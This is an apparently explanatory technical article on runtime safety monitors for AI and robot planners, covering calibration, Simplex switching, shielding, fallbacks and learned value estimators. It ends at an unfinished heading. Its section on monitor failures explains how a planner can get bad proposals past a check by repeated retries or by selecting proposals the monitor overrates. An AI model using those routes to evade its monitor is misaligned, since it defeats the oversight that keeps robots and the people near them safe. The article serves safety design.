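# Value, risk and uncertainty monitors for AI planners: how they work and how they fail

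## What planners and monitors are

An AI planner is a system that generates and compares possible courses of action before it acts. Some planners search through many action sequences, some rely on a learned rule of behaviour, and some are language models that write out a plan. A monitor is a separate component that examines each action or plan the planner proposes. It estimates how well the proposal will serve the task, how likely it is to cause harm, and how far those two estimates may be wrong. It then lets the proposal through, blocks it, replaces it or refers it to a person. Road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft already use checks of this general kind, according to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

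### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

For a sidewalk robot delivering a parcel from a shop to a house, the state at any moment consists of its position, its battery charge, the people and vehicles nearby, and anything else that affects what can happen next. An action is something the robot can choose to do in that state, such as rolling forward, waiting at the kerb or turning back. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state.

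The designers express what they want through a reward, a number the robot receives after each step. They might set it at −1 for every minute of travel and +30 for handing over the parcel. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rest of the trip. The short route crosses a road and takes six minutes, so its return is 30 − 6 = 24. A detour over a footbridge takes nine minutes, so its return is 30 − 9 = 21.

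Designers often make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1 the two returns stay at 24 and 21. With γ = 0.95 per minute they shrink to about 17.9 and 12.5, and the short route's lead grows because its +30 arrives sooner. With γ = 0 only the first minute counts, and the routes score the same. The planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, has a similar effect. A planner that looks five minutes ahead doesn't reach the door on either route, so it scores both at −5 unless it has an estimate of the return from later steps. A value function provides this estimate by giving the expected return from a state under a given policy.

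A planner has to work with expected outcomes because trips rarely go exactly to plan. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong, 2025) simulated robots among pedestrians and obstacles and found that routing which allows for uncertain travel times was more reliable than taking the conventional shortest path. A planner therefore needs a way to predict how a route may turn out. Many systems use a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next if the robot takes a given action.

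### Three questions about a proposal

A value monitor estimates how good a proposal is, a risk monitor estimates how dangerous it is, and an uncertainty monitor estimates how far those estimates can be trusted. Combining all of this into one score can hide the danger, even if the designer gives collisions a large negative reward. Suppose the road crossing returns 24 in 99 trips out of 100 and −276 in the one trip that ends in a collision. Its expected return is 0.99 × 24 − 0.01 × 276 = 21, the same as that of the footbridge, on which we assume nothing ever goes wrong. The score is therefore the same for a route that never causes a collision and one that causes a collision in every hundredth trip. A heavier penalty would break this tie, but it would only raise the number of saved minutes needed to make up for a collision.

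The score also doesn't show where the 1% came from. It might be based on ten thousand recorded crossings of that road, or on a model with no data from similar roads. According to Starship's help page *What can we help you with?*, the company's delivery robots cross only at points mapped in advance, and uncertainty alone is enough reason for a robot not to cross.

A proposal can be harmless but useless, such as one that keeps a robot from hitting anybody by never letting it leave the shop. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about existing vehicle filters, which mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres. The framework instead checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget.

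Probably the most damaging confusion in practice is between risk and uncertainty. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) measured its effect in a simulated arena where a robot with a laser range sensor steers around eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner sampled 50 action sequences at a time and chose the one that minimized the remaining distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Without the risk term, the robot collided in 26% of episodes. Wang then used disagreement among an ensemble (several models trained for the same job) as the risk term, on the common assumption that unpredictable places are dangerous, and collisions rose to 34%. When a small network trained on records of past collisions supplied the term instead, collisions fell to 14%, with the same planner and world model.

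The models disagreed where the sensor readings were ambiguous or the training data thin, whereas collisions happen at the edges of obstacles, so disagreement and collisions were only weakly correlated (below 0.15). The penalty pushed the robot towards predictable places, some of them right beside a hazard. Wang limits the finding to settings where the sensors show only part of the situation, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better where everything relevant is visible and motion is smooth. Ensemble disagreement can still indicate how far to trust the models' predictions, but a designer who wants to use it as a measure of danger must first check that it tracks danger.

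Current robot monitors use several such signals. *ReAP* (2026) describes two monitors, FIPER and SENTINEL. FIPER combines the novelty of the robot's observations with uncertainty about its action, while SENTINEL combines action uncertainty with a vision-language model's assessment of the robot's progress. Other methods score candidate actions before execution and select among them. The next section discusses how a monitor should turn several numbers into one decision.

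### Calibration and distribution shift

A single crossing either ends in a collision or does not, so nobody can check a predicted probability of 1% against one trip. Over many trips one can. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster: on the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Formally, let x be the situation, p(x) the predicted probability, and y a variable equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if

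E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that it puts out. The commonest measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, E|E[y | p(x)] − p(x)|, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

Calibration makes a threshold meaningful. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with an umbrella and 0.9p without one, so one should carry it whenever p is at least 0.1. If the forecaster is calibrated, this is the best rule for someone who has only the forecast, even if a better forecaster exists. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A risk estimator that assigned every proposal the average collision rate would be perfectly calibrated but would give no reason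 to prefer the footbridge to the road.

Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used to train or test a monitor and those in which it operates. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise without malice, such as photographs from another region, scans from another machine, or patients from another population. They found that methods that improve calibration under shift often worsen it under the original conditions.

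Different kinds of shift need different repairs. The robot may move to a district where busy roads are more common but each is just as dangerous as before. Or the streets may look the same while drivers have become less willing to stop. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows this difference for classifiers that can decline to answer. When the proportion of requests outside the system's remit rose to 30%, the precision of the answers it gave fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to match the new proportions raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the inputs stayed the same and only the correct outcomes changed, comparing old and new inputs did not reveal the change, and repair required freshly labelled cases.

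### Ranking outcomes and predicting them

A planner choosing between two routes only has to rank them correctly. Suppose its world model predicts ten minutes for the road and thirteen for the footbridge, when the true times are six and nine. Both predictions are four minutes too high, but the planner still correctly chooses the road. If two routes take nearly the same time, though, errors of only a few seconds can put them in the wrong order.

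Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested how closely a world model's prediction accuracy tracks its ability to choose good actions. They fixed the planner's candidates at 128 action sequences for each state, ran every one in a simulator, and compared the world model's choice with the true outcomes before and after further training. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but the choice of action improved significantly in only seven. In one task with a cube, error dropped by 23% and most of the selections changed, but 13% became better, 16% became worse, and the rest were ties. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the error having two parts. The part common to all candidates hardly affects their ranking, while the part that differs between candidates can reverse it. Training can therefore remove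 much of the common part without improving the choices.

*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result about data. In its planning task, the evidence needed to pick out good candidates levelled off earlier than the evidence needed to reconstruct their consequences in detail.

An error shared by all predictions matters little to a planner that only compares options, but it matters in full to a monitor, which usually compares a proposal with a fixed threshold. If the battery lasts twelve minutes and the footbridge route is predicted to take thirteen, the monitor will raise a false alarm and block the route, even though it would have taken nine. A risk estimator that halves every collision probability ranks all crossings correctly, but it causes misses, because the monitor lets through some crossings that are nearly twice as dangerous as the designers meant to allow.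 A test of ranking alone would not detect either estimator's error.

### Why the monitor is a separate component

Engineers generally prefer not to have a planner check itself, even though it already estimates how good its proposals are. In the design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a performance-driven controller proposes a desired action. A second mechanism passes the action on unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise overrides it with a safe action as close to the desired one as possible. Because the second mechanism has its own objective, engineers do not have to trade safety against speed in a single score. Its task is also simpler, so they can verify it without considering everything that makes for good performance, and they need not verify it again when the planner grows more complex or is replaced.

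In the tutorial's opening example, a human takes the planner's place. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed a good model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the training exercise. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantees of such systems no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

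A separate monitor can still make the same errors as the planner, however. If both learned from footage shot in daylight, both may miss the same dark car at night, and the monitor will then approve a proposal it should have rejected. Some of the clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models answering questions, a setting quite different from a robot and its monitor. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tend to err on the same items in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 between models on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors, with more among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The 2026 study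 could not determine whether models from the same family share more errors than other models do. It is therefore uncertain how much a designer gains by choosing a monitor from a different family, and measuring the overlap in errors directly is safer.

### Three ways a monitor can fail

Some monitors are wrong from the start. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) had several scorers rank 16 candidate robot actions in each of several states. In the states where some candidates succeeded and others failed, a learned value estimator scored a success above a failure 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based on image similarity and another based on a vision-language model's judgement of progress each did so 40% of the time. Only six states had mixed outcomes, far too few to show that any of these scorers is better or worse than chance. This kind of failure is easy to look for because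 it shows up on ordinary test cases with known outcomes.

A monitor can be right on average but wrong about the proposals a planner selects. Gopalan and Hu give a medical example, in which a predictor of disease may be calibrated over the whole population but badly wrong for patients with a particular history, who are too few to affect the average much. The proposals a planner submits are also a subgroup, and they are not a random sample, because a planner that favours high scores will favour proposals whose scores are too high. Simply retrying can also get a bad proposal past a monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a check that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals and a planner that keeps submitting bad ones until one passes. The chance that at least one passes within k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, which is 40%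 for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

The formula assumes that the check's errors on different proposals are independent. If the check errs on either all of the proposals or none, retrying adds no risk. If it never errs on more than one, the total risk is higher than the formula gives, up to k times 5% (and at most 100%). Researchers call it exploitation when a planner selects proposals that the monitor overrates, whether or not it intends to. Testing the monitor on randomly drawn proposals will not reveal exploitation.

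Finally, a monitor that was right can become wrong when conditions change, even if the planner behaves exactly as before. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied a standard correction to satellite-image classifiers, which rescales a model's confidence by a single constant fitted on clean images. On heavily clouded images, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that classifiers that abstain when unsure became confidently wrong as distribution shift grew, because their uncertainty estimates no longer identified the difficult cases. For the delivery robot, the first snowfall would make its danger estimate unreliable, along with the uncertainty estimate that should have kept it at the kerb, and no amount of testing on dry streets would have revealed this.

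## How a monitor decides on a proposed plan

A monitor has to decide before the robot acts. Robots update their commands many times a second, and the whole check must fit into one of these control cycles. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues report that the decision module of their path-following robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the cycle. The decision is usually simple. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing safety filters compare one number with a minimum and either leave the planner's action alone or change it.

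### From a proposal to an action

Suppose the delivery robot is at the kerb and its planner proposes to roll forward. A world model predicts where the robot and the approaching cars will be after that action. The monitor then computes a safety value for the predicted state, a number that says whether the best available response can still avoid failure. Finally it applies the switching rule:

execute the planner's action if V(s′) > δ, and the fallback's action otherwise.

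Here s′ is the predicted state, V is its safety value and δ is the threshold. If V is the smallest clearance, in metres, that the robot can still guarantee, a negative value means a collision is unavoidable. With δ = 0.1 m, the monitor allows a proposal that leaves a guaranteed clearance of 0.4 m and overrides one that leaves 0.05 m, even though the robot could still avoid a collision from the second state. If the monitor outputs a risk instead of a safety value, the inequality is reversed.

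In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used this rule with robot arms that work from camera images, including one that a person steered by remote control in the block-stacking game Jenga. They added a threshold on the world model's uncertainty. A threshold that is too strict makes the filter overcautious because it treats familiar situations as strange, while one that is too loose lets unreliable predictions through. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method explained in the section on distribution shift.

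Overriding the planner completely is only one possible response. The monitor can block the proposal and let the planner submit another. It can penalize the proposal, which lowers its score but still allows the planner to choose it if nothing better turns up. It can ask a person and hold the robot still in the meantime. It can also make a small correction, as in the design by Hobbs and colleagues. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe filters that do this under a limit on how fast a safety value h may fall:

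dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is the distance to a wall and α is 2 per second, a robot one metre away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot ten centimetres away at up to 0.2, so the robot slows gradually as it nears the wall. The plain switching rule does nothing until the robot reaches the boundary and then takes over entirely. If the planner keeps steering towards the boundary, control passes back and forth and the motion is jerky. In assisted motor racing, where the filter adjusts a human driver's actions, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety with Agency* that a filter with smoother interventions preserved drivers' agency significantly better than one that intervened only at the last moment.

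### The Simplex architecture

The switching rule predates most learned planners. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha on the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but cannot prove this for a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

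A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody knows what the correct command would have been. A monitor can still check whether a simple, trusted controller could stabilize the system from the state the command leads to. Sha's rule rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command, even if nobody can show it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had relied on for over 25 years.

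Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, in *RADICS*, list the four parts of such a system: an untrusted controller that performs better on average, a safe controller, a monitor that measures how close the system is to failure, and a decision module that chooses between the controllers. They tested it on traffic lights in a simulated two-by-two grid of junctions. The untrusted controller was a neural network trained on traffic of 500 vehicles an hour on each road into the grid, and the safe controller was a fixed timer. In that traffic, vehicles averaged 6.23 metres per second under the network and 5.61 under the timer. When traffic dropped to 100 vehicles an hour on every road but one, the average under the network fell to 3.42, even though fewer vehicles should have made the task easier, while the average under the timer rose to 5.90.

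A monitor that switched control to the timer once the average speed fell below 4 metres per second kept the average in this period at 4.66. Adding another monitor, which simulated the near future and could switch earlier, raised the average to 5.06. Over the whole run, including the return to normal traffic, the full system averaged 5.94, the timer alone 5.65 and the network alone 5.53. Wheatman and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They chose the unusual traffic because they knew the network handled it badly, so the figures illustrate how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how often it would help.

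The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If the decision module does so as soon as traffic recovers, the network fails again and control switches back and forth. Wheatman and colleagues required both measured and predicted speeds to be above 5 metres per second, and at least 60 seconds under the timer, before control returned. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for neural controllers, tested on an inverted pendulum and a rover. Software isolates the monitor and the safe controller from the neural network, so that a fault or cyber-attack on the network's side does not spread to them. The safe controller can also take over if the network responds too late.

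*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a safe controller need not offer the same functions as the planner it protects. For a delivery robot, the safe controller may only be able to stop. But the planner can operate only in states from which the safe controller has been shown to recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarge this set of states by switching among several safe controllers according to the context. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, learned agents serve as the untrusted controller, validated solvers and similar algorithms serve as the safe one, and a rules engine decides between them.

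### Shielding in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, and some of its trials may be dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, addressed this with a shield, a monitor that designers compute in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment can respond. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

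The example of a hot-water tank shows why a shield has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. A level of 95 litres breaks no rule, but opening the valve at that level could add 6 litres before it may close again. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

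When the shield replaces an action, the designers must also decide how to update the learner. They can penalize the action the learner proposed, or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, neither choice guarantees that the trained policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

These shields forbid an action if any response the model allows could lead to a violation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that works with probabilities instead. It computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world, where the agent walks on slippery ground beside lava, and removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

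### Why a veto needs a fallback

Blocking an action helps only if the robot has something safe to do instead. A drone flying too fast towards a wall may already be unable to avoid a collision, even though it has not hit anything yet. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore calls a state safe only if a robot in that state can avoid failure at all future times.

A delivery robot that rolls towards the road at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5² / 2 ≈ 1.1 metres to stop. A delay of 0.2 seconds in sensing and switching adds another 0.3 metres. If the monitor vetoes the plan one metre before the kerb, the robot still ends up in the road. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) requires enough lead time for these delays, a justified region from which the robot can recover, and rules for returning control.

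Model predictive shielding, which Hsu and colleagues describe, is one way to make sure that a fallback always exists. Before each action, the monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. It allows the action only if the fallback then brings the robot to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. Otherwise, the robot carries out the fallback from its current state, which an earlier check has already shown will work. So if the fallback works at the start and the model is accurate, the fallback works at every later step. A poor fallback succeeds from fewer states, so the monitor rejects more proposals and the fallback takes over more often. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) argues that, for AI systems that interact with people too, any fallback will do as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether it will succeed.

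The traffic-light monitor instead reacts to traffic that has already begun to deteriorate. Wheatman and colleagues therefore require that no single decision can cause total failure, a condition they think self-driving cars probably don't meet. A monitor that predicts the result of each proposal before the robot acts doesn't need this condition, but it depends on its predictions being accurate.

Stopping is the obvious fallback for a robot on a pavement, but a robot halfway across a road should probably continue to the far kerb. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a naively executed fallback can create new hazards. In its design, when a monitor finds that the robot's estimate of its own state has become unreliable, the robot switches to a fallback that uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy. During normal operation, the robot restricts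 its actions so that this fallback stays feasible. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks for road vehicles that abandon the task and bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition in finite time without violating safety constraints. It also points out that the handover between redundant systems can fail, and that there is little about this in the literature on safety algorithms. Asking a human operator can't replace a fallback, because the operator needs time to assess the situation and answer, so the robot can ask only where it can safely wait.

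### Hard limits and weighted sums

When several plans are available, a designer can use the risk estimate as a limit or as a cost. With a hard limit, the planner takes the most valuable plan whose risk is acceptable. With a weighted sum, it takes the plan with the highest value − λ × risk, where λ states how many units of value one certain collision is worth. Suppose the limit is 0.03 and the planner has three plans:

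| Plan | Value | Estimated collision risk | Standard error | Risk plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

If the monitor compares only the estimated risk with the limit, it admits B and C, and the planner chooses B. The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off, and for B it is twice as large as the estimate itself. If the monitor adds two standard errors to the estimate before the comparison, it admits only C. The robot then gives up 3 units of value because B's risk is too uncertain, even though B may be acceptable. More information could change the decision. If another look at the road cut B's standard error to 0.008 and left the estimate at 0.01, the estimate plus two standard errors would be 0.026 and B would pass.

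With the weighted sum, the choice of plan depends on λ. At λ = 50 the scores are 8 for A, 7.5 for B and 4.9 for C, so the planner chooses A, which the hard limit excludes. The planner switches to B once λ exceeds about 67 and to C once λ exceeds 375. As with the collision penalty in the route example, a high enough plan value can outweigh any risk. At λ = 100, a plan with value 30 and a collision risk of 0.2 scores 10 and beats B, which scores 7. Hsu and colleagues hold that safety is a hard requirement in safety-critical systems and should not be traded against performance.

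A hard limit ignores every difference in risk below it. If the monitor checked only estimated risk against the limit, a plan with value 8.1 and risk 0.029 would beat B, so the planner would accept almost three times the risk to gain 0.1 in value. A designer can avoid this by rejecting plans above the limit and ranking the rest by a weighted sum. A limit on each plan also doesn't cap the total risk. If a robot carried out a hundred independent plans, each with a risk of exactly 0.03, it would have a 95% chance of at least one collision. A real robot would need a far lower limit than the one in this example.

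Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, apply a hard limit to single actions. They train a safety critic, which estimates the probability of future failure after an action, and remove from the policy every action whose estimate exceeds a limit ε:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the original policy, π̄ the restricted one and Q the critic's estimate. The formula is undefined in a state where every action exceeds ε. A weighted sum always selects something, but a hard limit can leave the planner with nothing, and the system then needs a fallback.

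### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful proposals are rare. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor detects 95% of harmful proposals and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Among a million proposals, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless proposals. The probability that a blocked proposal was harmful is therefore

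95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or about 1 in 106. Better detection hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 harmful proposals would still be right in only about 1 alarm in 101. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the figure to about 1 in 12.

The monitor is still useful. The probability of harm is 0.01% for proposals overall but almost 1% for those that trigger an alarm. If each false alarm makes a delivery robot wait a minute at the kerb, preventing one collision takes about 105 minutes of waiting, which most people would accept. But if each alarm went to a human reviewer, a reviewer who approved every flagged proposal without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and the monitor would then prevent no harm.

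The balance also changes if the fallback is dangerous. Suppose the fallback is emergency braking in traffic, which causes a collision in 2% of uses. In a million proposals, the monitor would trigger it 10,094 times, causing about 202 collisions while preventing 95. The monitor should compare the risk of the proposal with the risk of the fallback, and under these assumptions it should let most of the flagged proposals through.

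False alarms can also bring a robot to a standstill. Hsu and colleagues recall the "freezing robot" problem of early social navigation, and prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. If a false alarm is random, the next proposal will probably pass, but a monitor that consistently classifies a shadow as a hole will block every attempt. Designers therefore need an alternative to waiting, such as a different route or a call to an operator. Unlimited retries are a poor alternative because they also give harmful proposals more chances to pass, as the calculation by Wan and colleagues showed.

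Counting false alarms isn't enough to tell how much they hurt performance. Wang and colleagues simulated a car on a small racetrack and compared several monitors with a numerical solution for the states from which the car could stay safe. All of the monitors corrected the controller's action in the same way. One neural monitor had a false alarm rate of 37% over the possible states, yet none of its test runs ended in a collision, and the car passed 90 gates on average, compared with 80 for the monitor based on the numerical solution. Misses were just as hard to interpret. A monitor that wrongly called states safe at a rate of only 2.4% let the car crash in 27 of 100 runs, while another with a rate of 8.5% had 14 crashes. These error rates are measured over the whole range of states, but a racing car visits only some of them and probably spends much of its time near the limits of safety. The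 results come from one track and one racing controller, and the gate counts exclude runs that ended in a crash.

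## How value estimators score a plan

The table lists assumed values of 10, 8 and 5 for plans A, B and C. A real monitor has to compute such values from a world model and past experience, and the results contain errors even before a planner starts searching for high scores.

### The parts of the score

A planner can simulate only a limited number of steps. A common score therefore adds up the predicted rewards for these steps and then adds a learned estimate of everything that comes later:

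score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(ŝₙ)

Here n is the planning horizon, γ the discount factor, and r̂₀ to r̂ₙ₋₁ the predicted rewards for the plan's n actions. The world model predicts ŝₙ, the state at the end of the plan, and the value function V estimates the return from there on. This estimate is called the terminal value. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced a widely used family of planners that learn the value function together with the world model.

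With the five-minute horizon of the earlier delivery example, both routes collect −5, so the terminal value decides between them. Without discounting, it is −1 + 30 = 29 for the road, which has one minute left, and −4 + 30 = 26 for the footbridge, which has four. If the estimator set the road's terminal value 4 too low, at 25, the planner would choose the footbridge.

A longer horizon makes the terminal value less important, but each predicted state depends on the one before it. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that errors from all the learned parts compound as the simulation goes deeper. They average a plan's scores over every horizon from 1 to n, which favours plans that stay good even when cut short. With this and several other changes, their planner matched an earlier planner's final performance in simulated control tasks after 57% fewer steps of experience.

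The terminal value also assumes that the agent will follow a particular policy after the plan ends. If V is the value of following a policy that crosses roads badly, it will undervalue every plan that ends at a kerb, even for a planner that crosses well.

### Learning from observed returns

The most direct way to train V is to record many trips, compute the return that followed each state, and fit a network to predict that return. This is called Monte Carlo regression. If the designers record only whether a task succeeded, the same method gives a probability of success.

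An observed return contains no errors from the estimator, but it is affected by every chance event in the rest of the attempt. If half of all attempts from some state succeed, an estimate of the success rate based on 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Every action in a failed attempt is also labeled a failure, including the good ones, and only a large number of attempts can average this out.

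The network has to extrapolate for any states and actions missing from the records. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, stresses that a system trained on a fixed set of records can't correct such predictions through further experience. The estimates also reflect the behaviour in the records. If the operators were clumsy, a promising state may have a low value only because they handled it badly.

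### Learning from later predictions

An estimator can also learn before a trip ends, by using its own estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return. This is called bootstrapping, and the standard method is temporal-difference learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the estimate changes as follows:

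V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the kerb has an estimated value of 20. The robot rolls forward for a minute, receives a reward of −1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 25. With γ = 1 the target is 24, and with α = 0.1 the kerb's estimated value rises to 20.4.

The target depends on only one random step, so it varies much less than a full return, but it includes any error in V(s′). *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared the two methods on simulated robot tasks. Bootstrapped estimates followed the robot's progress more consistently, but the two methods separated successes from failures about equally well.

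If the estimate of 25 is too high, the error passes to the estimate for the kerb, then to the estimate for the state before it, and so on back to the shop. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step updates and with 1/(1 − γʰ) for h-step updates. For γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 for one-step updates and about 10.5 for ten-step updates.

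Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with an artificial combination lock. It has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with one right action and one wrong one, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew longer, an estimator with one-step updates got worse faster than one with 64-step updates, although the correct values were equally hard to represent. More data doesn't necessarily help. Even with a billion recorded steps, none of four standard methods for learning from fixed records solved all four of the paper's very long simulated robot tasks. Park and colleagues mainly blame the length of the tasks.

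The errors are often overestimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) measured the terminal values of a planner for a simulated running humanoid. With a planning horizon of one step, the overestimate grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With a horizon of three steps, it grew faster at first and then slowed.

One remedy is to count several observed rewards before relying on an estimate. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) combined this with two other changes and raised the average return on a difficult balancing task from 98 to 387 (standard deviation 255 between training runs), but the average on a sitting task fell from 821 to 635. *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the task. Its estimator names the current subtask in words, such as one stage of hanging up a shirt, then predicts only the value of completing that subtask.

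The designer must also choose which action the estimator assumes in the next state. If it assumes the recorded action, it learns how good the recorded behaviour was. Singh and colleagues instead sample eight actions from the robot's policy and use the one with the highest estimated value, so that the estimator can learn about better behaviour than the records contain. But picking the highest estimate also favours actions whose estimates are too high. Younger trains only on recorded actions and gives extra weight to the better ones.

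### Learning from human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give either a number. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. If f(A) and f(B) are the scores of two plans, the model assumes that the probability of a person preferring A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(A) − f(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts f to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reader can therefore tell that a plan with a score of 7 is better than one with a score of 6, but not whether either plan is good.

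In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Bakshi and Bose used comparisons of this kind for simulated robots whose true rewards they knew. Crowd workers' choices agreed with the true ranking on 73% of 2,000 pairs of clips of a running robot. For a hopping robot they agreed on 64%, and 10–15% of the labels were ties. Bakshi and Bose themselves labelled clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without seeing the true rewards. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the true ranking on over 97% of pairs. The tasks and the labellers both differed, so the gap doesn't show that crowd workers are careless.

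Inconsistent labels affect the scores even when the ranking is correct. If people prefer the better of two plans 73% of the time, the best-fitting difference between their scores is about 1. At 97.6%, it is about 3.7. A designer who subtracts a fixed risk penalty from the score would then give risk more weight in the first case, only because the labels were noisier. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

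Bakshi and Bose treat a tie as a preference probability of one half, which pulls the two plans' scores together. This is right if the plans are equally good. But a labeller may also answer "can't tell" because the clip doesn't show the difference between the plans, and the estimator then learns to score them equally even though they differ.

### Using the estimate as a check

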